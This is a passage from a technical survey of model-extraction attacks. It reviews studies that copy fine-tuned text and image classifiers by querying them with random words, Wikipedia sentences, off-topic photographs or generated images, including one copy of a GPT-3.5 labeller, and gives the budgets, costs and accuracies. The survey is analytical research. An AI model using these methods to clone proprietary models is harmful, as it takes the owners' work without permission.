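The mismatch also affects the backbone, because corrections to the backbone pass through the head. In the derivation, the error came from the victim's head and the correction went back through an identical head, which produced the squared length. When the heads differ, the result is a product of two different terms and can be positive or negative. The copy's first errors also mostly reflect the difference between the heads and contain little information about D. Two random heads are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04, between rows of 768 entries, as in BERT-base.

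Brockers and colleagues worked out the effect of a partial mismatch. If the random error in a row of the student's auxiliary head is r times as long as the row itself, the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's change shrinks by a factor of at least √(1 + r²). At r = 1 the student would keep at most 71 per cent of the original cosine, though the formula is meant for small errors. Adding more outputs doesn't help, because they all have errors of the same kind.

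An attacker can partly correct the mismatch between the student's head and the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues show that while the two backbones are still similar, fitting the student's head to the teacher's outputs is an ordinary regression problem whose best solution is the teacher's head. An attacker could therefore freeze the public backbone, fit a head to the victim's answers, and only then train all the weights. The heads would roughly match by the time the backbone starts to change. This again depends on the attacker having the public backbone the victim started from, and on the owner not having changed it much.

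A generative language model's output layer, which scores every word piece in the vocabulary, is part of the public download, so the owner and the attacker start with the same one. The theorem's premise therefore fits a fine-tuned chatbot better than a fine-tuned classifier.

### Evidence from language models

Cloud and colleagues also tested language models. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on those numbers. Li and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba. Before training on the numbers, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of answers. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, it did so in 91.1 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent when the teacher had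 no such preference.

Students can acquire more than preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students partly learned a fixed function from four integers to four other integers. They applied it more accurately than the base model did with any of the prompts tested, including prompts with 128 worked examples. A function like this is closer to what a model thief wants than a preference is.

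Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training. Morgulis and Hewitt later obtained it with full fine-tuning in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its internal activations. Lawrence Feng's forum post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, also reports it with full fine-tuning, after he tuned the learning rate and the amount of data. These later results make it unlikely that LoRA is essential, but they also show that the effect depends heavily on the training settings.

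What a student learns from meaningless data may also stay tied to the context of that data, which would limit copying. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) as the training, the student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before any training.

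*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests most directly whether the starting weights have to match. It uses two families of small public language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose makers released versions with different initial random weights or different pretraining data. The table shows results for students trained on the teacher's number sequences. The gain is the percentage-point rise in the probability of the target animal, and the median gain includes only students that beat every control student.

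| Teacher and student | Pythia: students beating all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students beating all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data or data order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data or data order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

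The top row shows an identical-backbone attack, and the other rows show cross-backbone attacks. Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so copying doesn't require shared pretrained weights. Sharing them still helps a lot, especially in Pythia. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped much less, and in OLMo it had no visible benefit.

The advantage largely vanished in a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word piece. Students then acquired the preference from teachers built on other models about as readily as from teachers built on their own. In 13 of 30 pairings, the teacher built on a different model passed on more of the preference. The probabilities included those for animal names, so they revealed the preference directly. When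 the experimenters left animal names out of the comparison, transfer dropped sharply. Some remained between models with the same starting weights, but almost none passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

Shared weights seem to matter most when the answers contain no direct information about what is being copied. They seem to matter less when an attacker sends movie reviews to a sentiment classifier, since every answer is about sentiment. An attacker who sends random words falls between these two cases.

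How long the student had been pretrained also mattered. Tang and colleagues tested versions of Pythia from different points in pretraining. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference on to students from late in pretraining. Late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000. This held in all 33 sets of comparisons. An attacker may therefore need a well-trained backbone to learn from the victim at all, whether or not it is the victim's own.

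### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Separate research helps explain why any good backbone might be enough for copying. Each answer from the model gives the attacker at most a few equations about the millions of weights the owner changed. If the useful part of that change had only a few hundred independent components, the attacker might need far fewer answers.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers must be trained to fine-tune a model for a task. They drew a fixed random projection M, which turns a short list v of d numbers into a change to all the weights. They then fine-tuned the model θ₀ + Mv, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, by training only v. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which this training reaches 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning.

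The intrinsic dimensions were small. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and BERT-base needed 1,608. To recognise duplicate questions, a task with about 363,000 training examples, they needed 774 and 8,030 respectively. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model themselves, the intrinsic dimension of its tasks kept falling as pretraining went on. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions than smaller ones.

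The experiment shows only that some good solution exists among the changes that M can produce. Owners normally train all the weights, so the victim's D may lie outside that set, and a few hundred queries may not be enough to expose a victim built on RoBERTa-Large. That number should be enough if the owner had trained only v and the attacker knew M, because each probability from a two-class service would then give roughly one equation in 207 unknowns. The threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85 per cent, a restricted model needs only 76.5 to count as a success. So the 207 numbers describe a decent model for the task, which may differ from the victim on many inputs.

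Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones is at most of order √(d/m), where m is the number of labelled examples. They note that this bound covers only models trained within the small subspace. It also requires training and test examples from the same source, so it doesn't apply to queries made of random words. The bound is also loose. If its unstated constant were 1, an attacker with d = 207 would need 82,800 queries to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points, which is more than Krishna and colleagues used to copy a sentiment classifier.

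The work is still relevant to the attacker's choice of backbone. An attacker who wants an accurate copy can use any change that solves the task, not just D, and a strong backbone different from the victim's also has small changes that solve it. This argument applies less to an attacker who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the victim, because those mistakes may depend on details of D that the task doesn't require.

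### What a change of backbone should do

Suppose that the attacker gives up the victim's backbone and uses another. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Another backbone of equal quality | A stronger backbone |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the features and only has to find the head | Exact recovery fails, and agreement drops to what the new features allow | Accuracy may rise, but exact recovery still fails |
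| Both models start from the same weights | The copy gets worse, most of all with few or off-topic queries | The copy still loses the benefit of the shared start, which better features may or may not offset |
| Any strong backbone needs few labels | Little changes | The copy improves, even though it has less in common with the victim |

The first row applies in full only to frozen backbones. For fine-tuned victims, a single swap of the attacker's backbone can't separate the explanations in the other two rows, because the new backbone differs from the old one in both identity and quality. If an attacker on RoBERTa copies a BERT victim better than an attacker on BERT does, RoBERTa's better features may have hidden the value of a shared start. A fair test needs victims and attackers on both backbones. Each victim will be easiest to copy from its own backbone if the shared start matters more,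 while the same backbone will work better on both victims if quality matters more.

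## Experiments with random and off-topic queries

Krishna and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that an attacker can copy a fine-tuned model with meaningless queries. In their main experiments, the victim and the copy both started from BERT-large, so the attacks' success doesn't show whether the attacker needed the victim's starting weights. The details of what the copies learned and where they failed are more informative.

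### How to make a query out of nothing

Krishna and colleagues trained victim models for four tasks. Two were SST-2 (sentiment) and MNLI (sentence pairs), which also appeared in the algebraic attack above. In SQuAD 1.1, the model reads a paragraph and a question and picks out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. The attacker had no examples from any of these tasks and made queries in two ways.

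The first kind of query used random words. For SST-2, the attacker chose a typical sentence length and filled it with words drawn at random from the 10,000 most frequent in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The victim model rated one of these queries, "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", 99.45 per cent positive. The second kind used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. For SST-2 and MNLI, the attacker replaced the rarer words with random frequent ones, so even these queries were often ungrammatical.

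Tasks with two-part inputs needed extra rules. For MNLI, the attacker wrote the first sentence as before and made the second by replacing three words in the first. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the attacker built the question from words in the paragraph and began it with a suitable word, such as "what" for SQuAD or "is" for BoolQ.

The rules for building queries had a large effect on the copy's accuracy. The MNLI copy reached 52.0 per cent when the attacker paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and 76.0 per cent when the second sentence was the first with three words changed. Krishna and colleagues found that the victim almost always labelled unrelated sentences "neutral" or "contradiction", and usually chose "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) when the second was a shuffled version of the first. Changing three or four words produced a balanced mix of all three labels. On SQuAD,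 leaving out each question's opening word and question mark lowered the random-word copy's F1 score, which measures word overlap, from 79.1 to 71.0.

The random queries used no labelled data, but constructing them required knowing what the task's inputs look like. With words drawn at random from MNLI's own vocabulary, the copy reached 78.1 per cent, slightly above the 77.8 per cent it reached with Wikipedia sentences. An attacker wouldn't normally have that vocabulary, but the result suggests that familiar words helped more than grammar did.

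### Results and budgets

In the main runs, the attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples: 67,349 for SST-2, 392,702 for MNLI, 87,599 for SQuAD and 9,427 for BoolQ. Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth to ten times that size. The table gives the copies' accuracy in per cent (F1 for SQuAD). The rows marked "real data" show the victim's own model trained on that fraction of the owner's labelled examples.

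| Task | Trained on | 0.1× | 0.5× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Real data | 90.4 | 92.5 | 93.1 | – |
| | Random words | 75.9 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| | Wikipedia | 89.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | Real data | 81.9 | 85.1 | 85.8 | – |
| | Random words | 59.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| | Wikipedia | 68.0 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD | Real data | 84.1 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – |
| | Random words | 60.6 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
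| | Wikipedia | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| BoolQ | Real data | 63.3 | 69.9 | 76.1 | – |
| | Wikipedia | 62.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 70.3 |

With the full budget of random-word queries, the copy came within 3 points of the victim on SST-2 but fell 9.5 points short on MNLI and 11.5 points short on SQuAD.

These attacks saved the attacker the work of collecting and labelling data, but most of them used as many queries as the owner had training examples. With a tenth as many, about 6,700 queries, Wikipedia text still gave 89.6 per cent accuracy on SST-2, close to the 90.4 per cent the owner would have got from the same number of real labelled reviews. Random words gave only 75.9 per cent.

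MNLI models were much harder to copy. The best copy used nearly two million Wikipedia queries and scored 79.7 per cent. An owner could have reached 81.9 per cent by training on about 39,000 real labelled pairs.

The full SST-2 attack cost $62.35 at Google's 2019 prices, or just under a tenth of a cent per query. Krishna and colleagues estimated $115 for SQuAD and $388 for MNLI, using Google's prices for other kinds of text analysis because it didn't sell services for those two tasks. They advise against relying on the exact figures, since providers often give away some queries and an attacker could open several accounts.

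Withholding probabilities barely reduced the copies' accuracy. When the victim returned only its top label, the accuracy of copies trained on Wikipedia text fell from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent on SST-2 and from 77.8 to 77.1 per cent on MNLI. But these runs used the full query budget, and Krishna and colleagues report no hard-label results for random words or for small budgets, where the copy has to learn more from each answer.

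### What a copy learns from nonsense

The victim was wrong on 6.9 per cent of the SST-2 test sentences. The copy trained on random words was 90.1 per cent accurate and agreed with the victim on 92.8 per cent of the sentences. With only two possible answers, these figures imply that both models were wrong on 4.8 per cent of the sentences, so the copy repeated about 70 per cent of the victim's mistakes.

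Shared mistakes are weak evidence of a faithful copy because some sentences are hard to classify. A second model trained on the same real reviews, with no access to the victim model, would make many of the same mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues measured how alike such separately trained models are on SQuAD by training five victims on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The table compares the average F1 agreement between pairs of these victims with the F1 agreement between a copy and the victim it was trained on.

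| Questions | Two separately trained victims | A copy and its victim |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 86.6 (copy trained on Wikipedia queries); 78.1 (random words) |
| Made from Wikipedia text | 53.0 | 59.2 (copy trained on Wikipedia queries) |
| Made from random words | 41.2 | 50.5 (copy trained on random words) |

On real questions, the copies agreed with their victim less than a separately trained model did. On artificial questions, they agreed with it more than that model did, but only by 6 to 9 points, even though they had trained on tens of thousands of the victim's answers to questions of the same kind. The copies seem to have learned mostly how to do the task and only a little about this victim.

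The first column shows that the five victims often gave different answers to the same nonsense queries, even though all five started from the same BERT-large and were trained on the same data. Those answers must depend partly on chance differences in training, such as the initial weights of the head. The copies also matched their victims on nonsense much less well than they should have if a shared start made every answer a good guide to the victim's weights. This is only indirect evidence about the role of shared weights, because no model in the comparison had a different backbone.

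Krishna and colleagues then sorted a large pool of artificial questions by how far the five victims agreed on them. Copies trained on the high-agreement questions were consistently better than copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement ones, and the gap was widest for small training sets. An answer that five victims share is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The useful part of an answer to nonsense therefore seems to be what all SQuAD models built on BERT have in common. (An attacker with one victim can't sort queries this way. Krishna and colleagues suggest comparing several copies instead, but they left that for later work.)

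Even the questions on which all five victim models agreed made little sense to people. Three graduate students answered 20 such questions made from random words, and on average their answers exactly matched the victims' 22 per cent of the time. The rate was 23 per cent for questions made from Wikipedia text. On real SQuAD questions, the students matched the correct answers 77 per cent of the time. All three students gave the same answer to only two of the 20 random-word questions, and they said that they had looked for words that the question and the paragraph shared. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Most of what the copies learned from these answers was not visible to people reading the text.

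### The task that random words could not copy

On BoolQ, training on random words failed to converge, and Krishna and colleagues give no score for it. They suggest that a yes or no may carry too little information for such a complex task, or that the victim model may have been too inaccurate to learn from. The victim was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

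Having only two possible answers can't fully explain the result, because SST-2 also has two and random words worked there. The kind of judgement each task requires is a more likely cause. Single words often reveal whether a review is positive, so even a random string can be informative. Deciding whether a paragraph supports a "yes" means relating its statements to the question, which can't be done with a random string because it makes no statements.

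Wikipedia paragraphs did only slightly better on BoolQ. With 9,427 queries, the copy reached 66.8 per cent accuracy, less than 5 points above the score for always giving the more common answer. With a tenth as many queries, it did no better than that constant answer. The attacker needed about 47,000 queries to reach 69.8 per cent, which the owner could have matched with about 4,700 real labelled examples. With 471,350 queries, the $500 attack mentioned earlier, the copy reached 72.7 per cent. Its agreement with the victim rose to 84.7 per cent, from 72.5 per cent with 9,427 queries.

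### Attacks with a few hundred queries

*MeaeQ* tests much smaller budgets, between 120 and 960 queries, against victims that return only hard labels. Victims and copies both started from BERT-base. The four tasks were SST-2, detecting hate speech, judging long film reviews from IMDB, and sorting news reports by topic (AG News). As a baseline, the researchers sent random Wikipedia sentences, as Krishna and colleagues had done. They mention, without giving figures, that strings of random words didn't work well.

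Their own method chooses all the sentences before sending any. A public language model trained on MNLI estimates the probability that each Wikipedia sentence implies a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." The attacker keeps the sentences with a probability of at least 95 per cent, sorts them into as many groups of similar sentences as there are queries to send, and sends the most central sentence from each group.

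The table shows agreement with the victim in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 ± 0.0 | 75.8 ± 4.5 |
| | 574 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 81.0 ± 2.6 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 ± 7.7 | 82.5 ± 3.6 |
| | 536 | 78.6 ± 8.0 | 86.5 ± 1.5 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 ± 3.8 | 65.3 ± 9.1 |
| | 320 | 63.2 ± 8.0 | 79.9 ± 2.0 |
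| AG News | 360 | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.9 ± 3.3 |
| | 960 | 82.3 ± 3.0 | 85.3 ± 1.8 |

Random sentences failed completely against the hate-speech victim. All ten copies trained on 191 of them had the same agreement with the victim, which suggests that each copy had learned to give one label to everything. The cause is probably label imbalance. When the researchers sent random Wikipedia sentences to an online hate-speech detector, it returned one label up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, 191 queries would include only about six examples of the rarer label, so the copy would learn little from them. Krishna and colleagues met the same problem when they paired unrelated sentences for MNLI.

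Selection helped least on AG News. The researchers point out that Wikipedia articles already resemble news, so random sentences were not far off topic.

In a further test, against the IMDB victim, relevant queries produced closer copies than random text. Copies trained on 120 film reviews from the victim's own training data reached 75.5 per cent agreement on average, while copies trained on 800 random Wikipedia sentences reached 66.8 per cent. With 800 reviews from the training data, agreement rose to 85.6 per cent.

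The attacker can also use a public pretrained model to filter the sentences in the selection step. This model needs no connection to the victim, so it helps even if the attacker doesn't know the victim's backbone.

In one experiment in the paper, the victim and the copy did not share a backbone. The victim was GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, instructed to label sentences as hate speech or not. Its weights were not public. After about 1,500 selected queries, a copy built on RoBERTa-large agreed with it on 85.4 per cent of test sentences, compared with 59.8 per cent for a copy trained on random Wikipedia sentences. These are the best of ten runs, so a typical attack would do somewhat worse.

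### Unrelated photographs

Off-topic queries had already worked on image models. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) copied four image classifiers by sending them photographs that had little or nothing to do with their tasks. Each classifier started as a ResNet-34, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The owner then trained it to recognise general objects, bird species, indoor scenes or stages of diabetic eye disease. In the main experiments, the copy also started as a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet.

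The attacker didn't know the victim's training data or what its classes meant, but received a full list of probabilities for every photograph. The queries came from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr. The table shows the accuracy of the victims and of copies trained on 60,000 randomly chosen photographs. The last column shows the accuracy of copies trained on the victim's answers to its own training images.

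| Victim's task | Victim's training images | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim | Copy: ImageNet | Copy: OpenImages | Copy: victim's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 23,300 | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 82.6% |
| 200 bird species | 6,000 | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 14,300 | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| 5 stages of eye disease | 34,100 | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 54.3% |

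The eye-disease result is the most surprising. The copy reached 47.7 per cent accuracy, about four-fifths of the victim's, although guessing would give 20 per cent and neither collection of photographs had a category for the disease. On birds, the copy learned nearly as much from 60,000 mostly unrelated photographs as from the victim's own 6,000 bird images. Here too the attacker sent more queries than the owner had training examples, ten times as many for birds.

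Both models had already seen the ImageNet photographs during pretraining, which might have made those queries unusually effective. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the OpenImages results were within 4 points of the ImageNet results on every task and better on indoor scenes.

An off-topic photograph can help train the copy because the victim returns probabilities as well as a label. As a hypothetical example, a bird classifier shown a taxi would still have to divide its probability among 200 species. If a yellow taxi raised the probabilities for yellow birds slightly, the copy would learn something about how the victim uses colour. Tests with less detailed answers support this explanation. When the object classifier returned only its top label, the copy kept 76 to 84 per cent of its original accuracy. With the two highest probabilities it kept 91 per cent, and with five it kept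 96 per cent. The loss from using only the top label is much larger than Krishna and colleagues found for text, probably because a list of 256 probabilities holds far more detail than a list of two or three.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which a learning algorithm used the victim's answers to choose which categories of photograph to send next. Against the bird classifier, the algorithm increasingly chose pictures of birds and other animals, and the copy's accuracy with OpenImages rose from 65.6 to 70.1 per cent. Against the eye-disease classifier, adaptation didn't help reliably, and with ImageNet photographs it lowered accuracy from 47.7 to 44.6 per cent. Adaptation helped more when the pool of pictures contained the victims' training images. The copy of the bird classifier then needed 10,000 queries instead of 60,000 to reach 68.3 per cent.

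All these copies began from a pretrained network, and the attack seems to require this. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested Knockoff Nets, and according to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack still did well when the copy and the victim had different architectures, provided that both had been pretrained. Networks with different architectures can't have the same starting weights, so this finding suggests that the attack depends on good pretraining in general rather than on a shared starting point.

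### Images invented by a generator

A photograph of a dog is off topic for a bird classifier, but it still has edges, textures and objects that a pretrained network can process. Other attacks use no real images. In data-free model extraction (DFME), the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to produce query images that are useful for copying. Methods of this type build on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator in competition with another network.

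Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, ran DFME and Knockoff Nets against the same five victims with 10,000 queries each. The victims were large image models that their owners had adapted with LoRA, and their accuracies ranged from 86 to 99 per cent. Knockoff Nets used pictures from a collection of three million captioned web images as queries. The table gives the copies' accuracy in per cent.

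| Victim's task | Guessing | DFME, victim's backbone | DFME, another backbone | Web images, victim's backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUBS200) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 70.95 |
| 256 kinds of object | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 85.69 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 1.5 | 2.71 | 1.33 | 79.18 |
| 101 dishes | 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.89 | 82.53 |
| 102 flowers | 1.0 | 2.81 | 1.46 | 76.24 |

DFME barely did better than guessing, even when the copy started from the same pretrained weights as the victim. On three tasks, it was about twice as accurate with the victim's backbone as with another one. The theory of shared starting weights predicts a difference in this direction, but a copy that is right 3% of the time is useless, and differences this small may not appear again if the experiment is repeated.

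DFME may have failed because a budget of 10,000 queries was too small to test it fairly. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that DFME and a similar attack, MAZE, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Wang and colleagues say that generating effective high-resolution images can take tens of millions of queries.

But with web images, 10,000 queries were enough to make good copies of the same victims from the same backbone. The budget was therefore large enough for copying, but too small for an attacker who also has to learn how to make useful images. Wang and colleagues measured how far each attack's queries were from the victims' training images using FID, a standard measure of the distance between the features of two sets of images. The web images scored between 9 and 56, where lower is closer, and DFME's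 images scored between 179 and 226. After 10,000 queries, DFME's generator was still producing images very different from the victims' training images.

So the type of input is the more direct cause, and the budget matters because it limits how good the generator can become. A larger budget might not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing nearly the same image. They were also testing DFME as a rival to their own method, so it may have scored no better than chance because it was poorly tuned. A cleaner experiment would send a fixed set of noise images to a victim, start the copy from the victim's backbone, and raise the number of queries from thousands to millions. If the copy never improved, that would show that the images cause the failure regardless of budget.

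Earlier work gives some reason to expect that result for deep image networks. Krishna and colleagues cite studies in which such networks put most noise images into a single class. The victim would then give nearly the same answer to every query, as the hate-speech detector did with random sentences. Noise did work for the small digit classifiers described above, but those students had the same starting weights as their teacher, including those of the output layer.

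Random words are a much milder kind of nonsense than random pixels, because each word appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data and only the order is wrong. Krishna and colleagues made the nonsense worse by drawing the words of a SQuAD paragraph uniformly from the whole Wikipedia vocabulary, which includes many rare words. The copy then scored 72.6 F1, compared with 80.7 when they drew words in proportion to their frequency.

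## Experiments that change the attacker's starting model

In most experiments so far, the attacker started from the same public model as the owner. Several groups have since changed the attacker's starting model and measured the effect. With text, attackers did better starting from a stronger model than from a matching one. With images, one study found that copies performed very poorly without the owner's backbone, while others found small losses or none. Much of this disagreement comes from which replacement models the researchers chose.

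### Swapping BERT for other text models

Krishna and colleagues built victim models on BERT-base and BERT-large, then used Wikipedia queries to copy each victim, starting from each of the two BERT models. The table gives the copies' accuracy on MNLI (sentence pairs) and F1 score on SQuAD (questions about a paragraph).

| Victim started from | Copy started from | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
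| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

BERT-large was the better starting point against both victims, even the one built on BERT-base. Averaged over the two victims, it added about 3 points on each task. Whichever model the attacker used, the copy was also more accurate when the victim had started from the same one, by an average of 2.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD. Krishna and colleagues call such matching "a secondary concern". It did help less than using the bigger model, but its benefit was still more than half as large.

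Some of that benefit may not come from shared weights. BERT-base has half as many layers as BERT-large, so it may be less able to imitate the larger model's answers whatever weights it starts from. The differences are also small, and the table has only one figure for each combination.

Krishna and colleagues then attacked a BERT-large victim with two quite different models. XLNet-large is a pretrained text model that does better than BERT-large on many tasks and shares none of its weights. QANet is a small question-answering network with 1.3 million weights and no language pretraining, although one version used GloVe, a public set of pretrained word vectors. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD. The first column is for models trained on real questions with correct answers, and the other two are for models trained on the victim's answers to artificial questions.

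| Starting model | Real questions | Wikipedia queries | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| QANet with word vectors | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without them | 70.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Attackers who started from XLNet made better copies of a BERT victim than those who started from BERT. If shared weights helped much, BERT should have lost less accuracy than XLNet when trained on the victim's answers instead of real questions. With Wikipedia queries, BERT lost more, 4.5 points against XLNet's 3.6. With random words, where a shared start should help most, BERT lost only slightly less, 11.5 points against 11.9.

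QANet with word vectors lost 20.7 points on Wikipedia queries. The victim's answers were not to blame, because QANet scored 79.5 when it trained on the victim's answers to real questions. A network without pretraining can therefore learn the task from the victim, but it needs realistic questions to do so. A pretrained model already knows how words relate to one another in ordinary text, which probably helps it apply what it learns from odd queries to real ones. Even word vectors, a modest form of pretraining, raised the random-word copy from 43.2 to 55.9. (QANet is also far smaller than BERT, so pretraining is not the only difference.)

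*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) used BERT-base as the attacker's model throughout and varied the victim instead. The victims were BERT-large and two sizes each of RoBERTa and XLNet, all trained on a collection of customer reviews. The copies were between 85.4 and 86.1 per cent accurate, and the copy of BERT-large scored lowest. BERT-base and BERT-large have different weights, so this shows only that being in the same model family gave no advantage.

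The most accurate victim, XLNet-large, did not produce the most accurate copy either. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), an earlier account of this test, suggests that the victim's training data and the attacker's queries were too different for the copy to benefit. But the best two copies differed by only 0.1 points, so chance is an equally good explanation.

A mismatch may matter more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to attack the victim. According to *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), inputs designed to fool the copy were less likely to fool the victim when the two had different architectures. Krishna and colleagues measured only accuracy when they swapped models, so their results don't show how much agreement with the victim an attacker loses by choosing XLNet.

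### Pretrained attackers and victims without pretraining

If the victim wasn't built on a public pretrained model, any benefit an attacker gets from pretraining can't come from shared weights. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this in federated learning, where several parties train one model together without pooling their data. The victims were ResNet image classifiers that seem to have started from random weights. One task was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The victim was trained on half of the training images and the attacker used the other half as queries, so the queries showed the same kinds of objects the victim had learned to classify.

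With 5,000 queries, copies that started from random weights reached 52 to 53 per cent accuracy, and pretrained copies reached 64 to 67 per cent. With 25,000 queries, accuracy rose to 68 to 69 per cent and about 76 per cent, respectively. Pretrained copies were more accurate with 10,000 queries than randomly initialised copies were with 25,000. On an easier task, recognising items of clothing, the advantage of pretraining was 2 to 4 percentage points with 5,000 queries and about 1 point with 25,000.

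Pretraining also raised the copy's agreement with the victim, but by less than it raised accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 run, a pretrained copy reached 75.8 per cent accuracy, close to the victim's 76.2 per cent, but the two models gave the same answer on only 70.9 per cent of test images. Pretraining had helped the copy learn the task but had not made it a close replica of the victim.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* varied both the attacker's starting model and the victim. The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs and built copies from two pretrained networks with different architectures, ResNet-34 and VGG16. Some victims had started from a pretrained ResNet-34, and others were small networks trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

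| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy from ResNet-34 | Copy from VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 90.1 |
| Traffic signs, trained from scratch | 91.5 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 84.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |

VGG16 made slightly better copies of the victims trained from scratch, so it was not a weaker starting point in general. Against the ResNet-34 victims, it did about 5 points worse. After adjusting for VGG16's lead on the victims trained from scratch, matching added 6.4 points on traffic signs and 8.6 on CIFAR-10. This is some of the best evidence that matching itself helps, although the matched models had the same architecture as well as the same starting weights.

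The victim's own pretraining made a much bigger difference. Copies of the victims trained from scratch were 18 to 40 points less accurate than copies of the pretrained ones. One likely reason is that a victim pretrained on ImageNet still has features that describe dogs and boats, so its answers to such photographs follow patterns that another ImageNet model can learn. A network that has only ever seen traffic signs has no reason to treat dogs and boats in any consistent way. (These victims were also smaller and less accurate.)

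This would make off-topic queries the problem, and the results of Ahamed and colleagues support that. Their attacker reached 76 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 on-topic images. The attacker here reached only 61 to 65 per cent with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, even though the victim was more accurate than most of theirs.

### Copies that collapsed without the victim's backbone

Wang and colleagues report by far the largest losses from a change of backbone. Their victims were the LoRA-adapted ViT-Base models from the DFME test above, which are vision transformers, a type of image network. Owner and attacker both used LoRA at rank 4, and the attacker again had 10,000 queries and received full probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets with web photographs and their own method, StolenLoRA, with generated pictures. The table gives the copies' accuracy in per cent. The StolenLoRA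 columns are for the version that chooses its queries.

| Victim's task | Knockoff Nets, victim's backbone | Knockoff Nets, another backbone | StolenLoRA, victim's backbone | StolenLoRA, another backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
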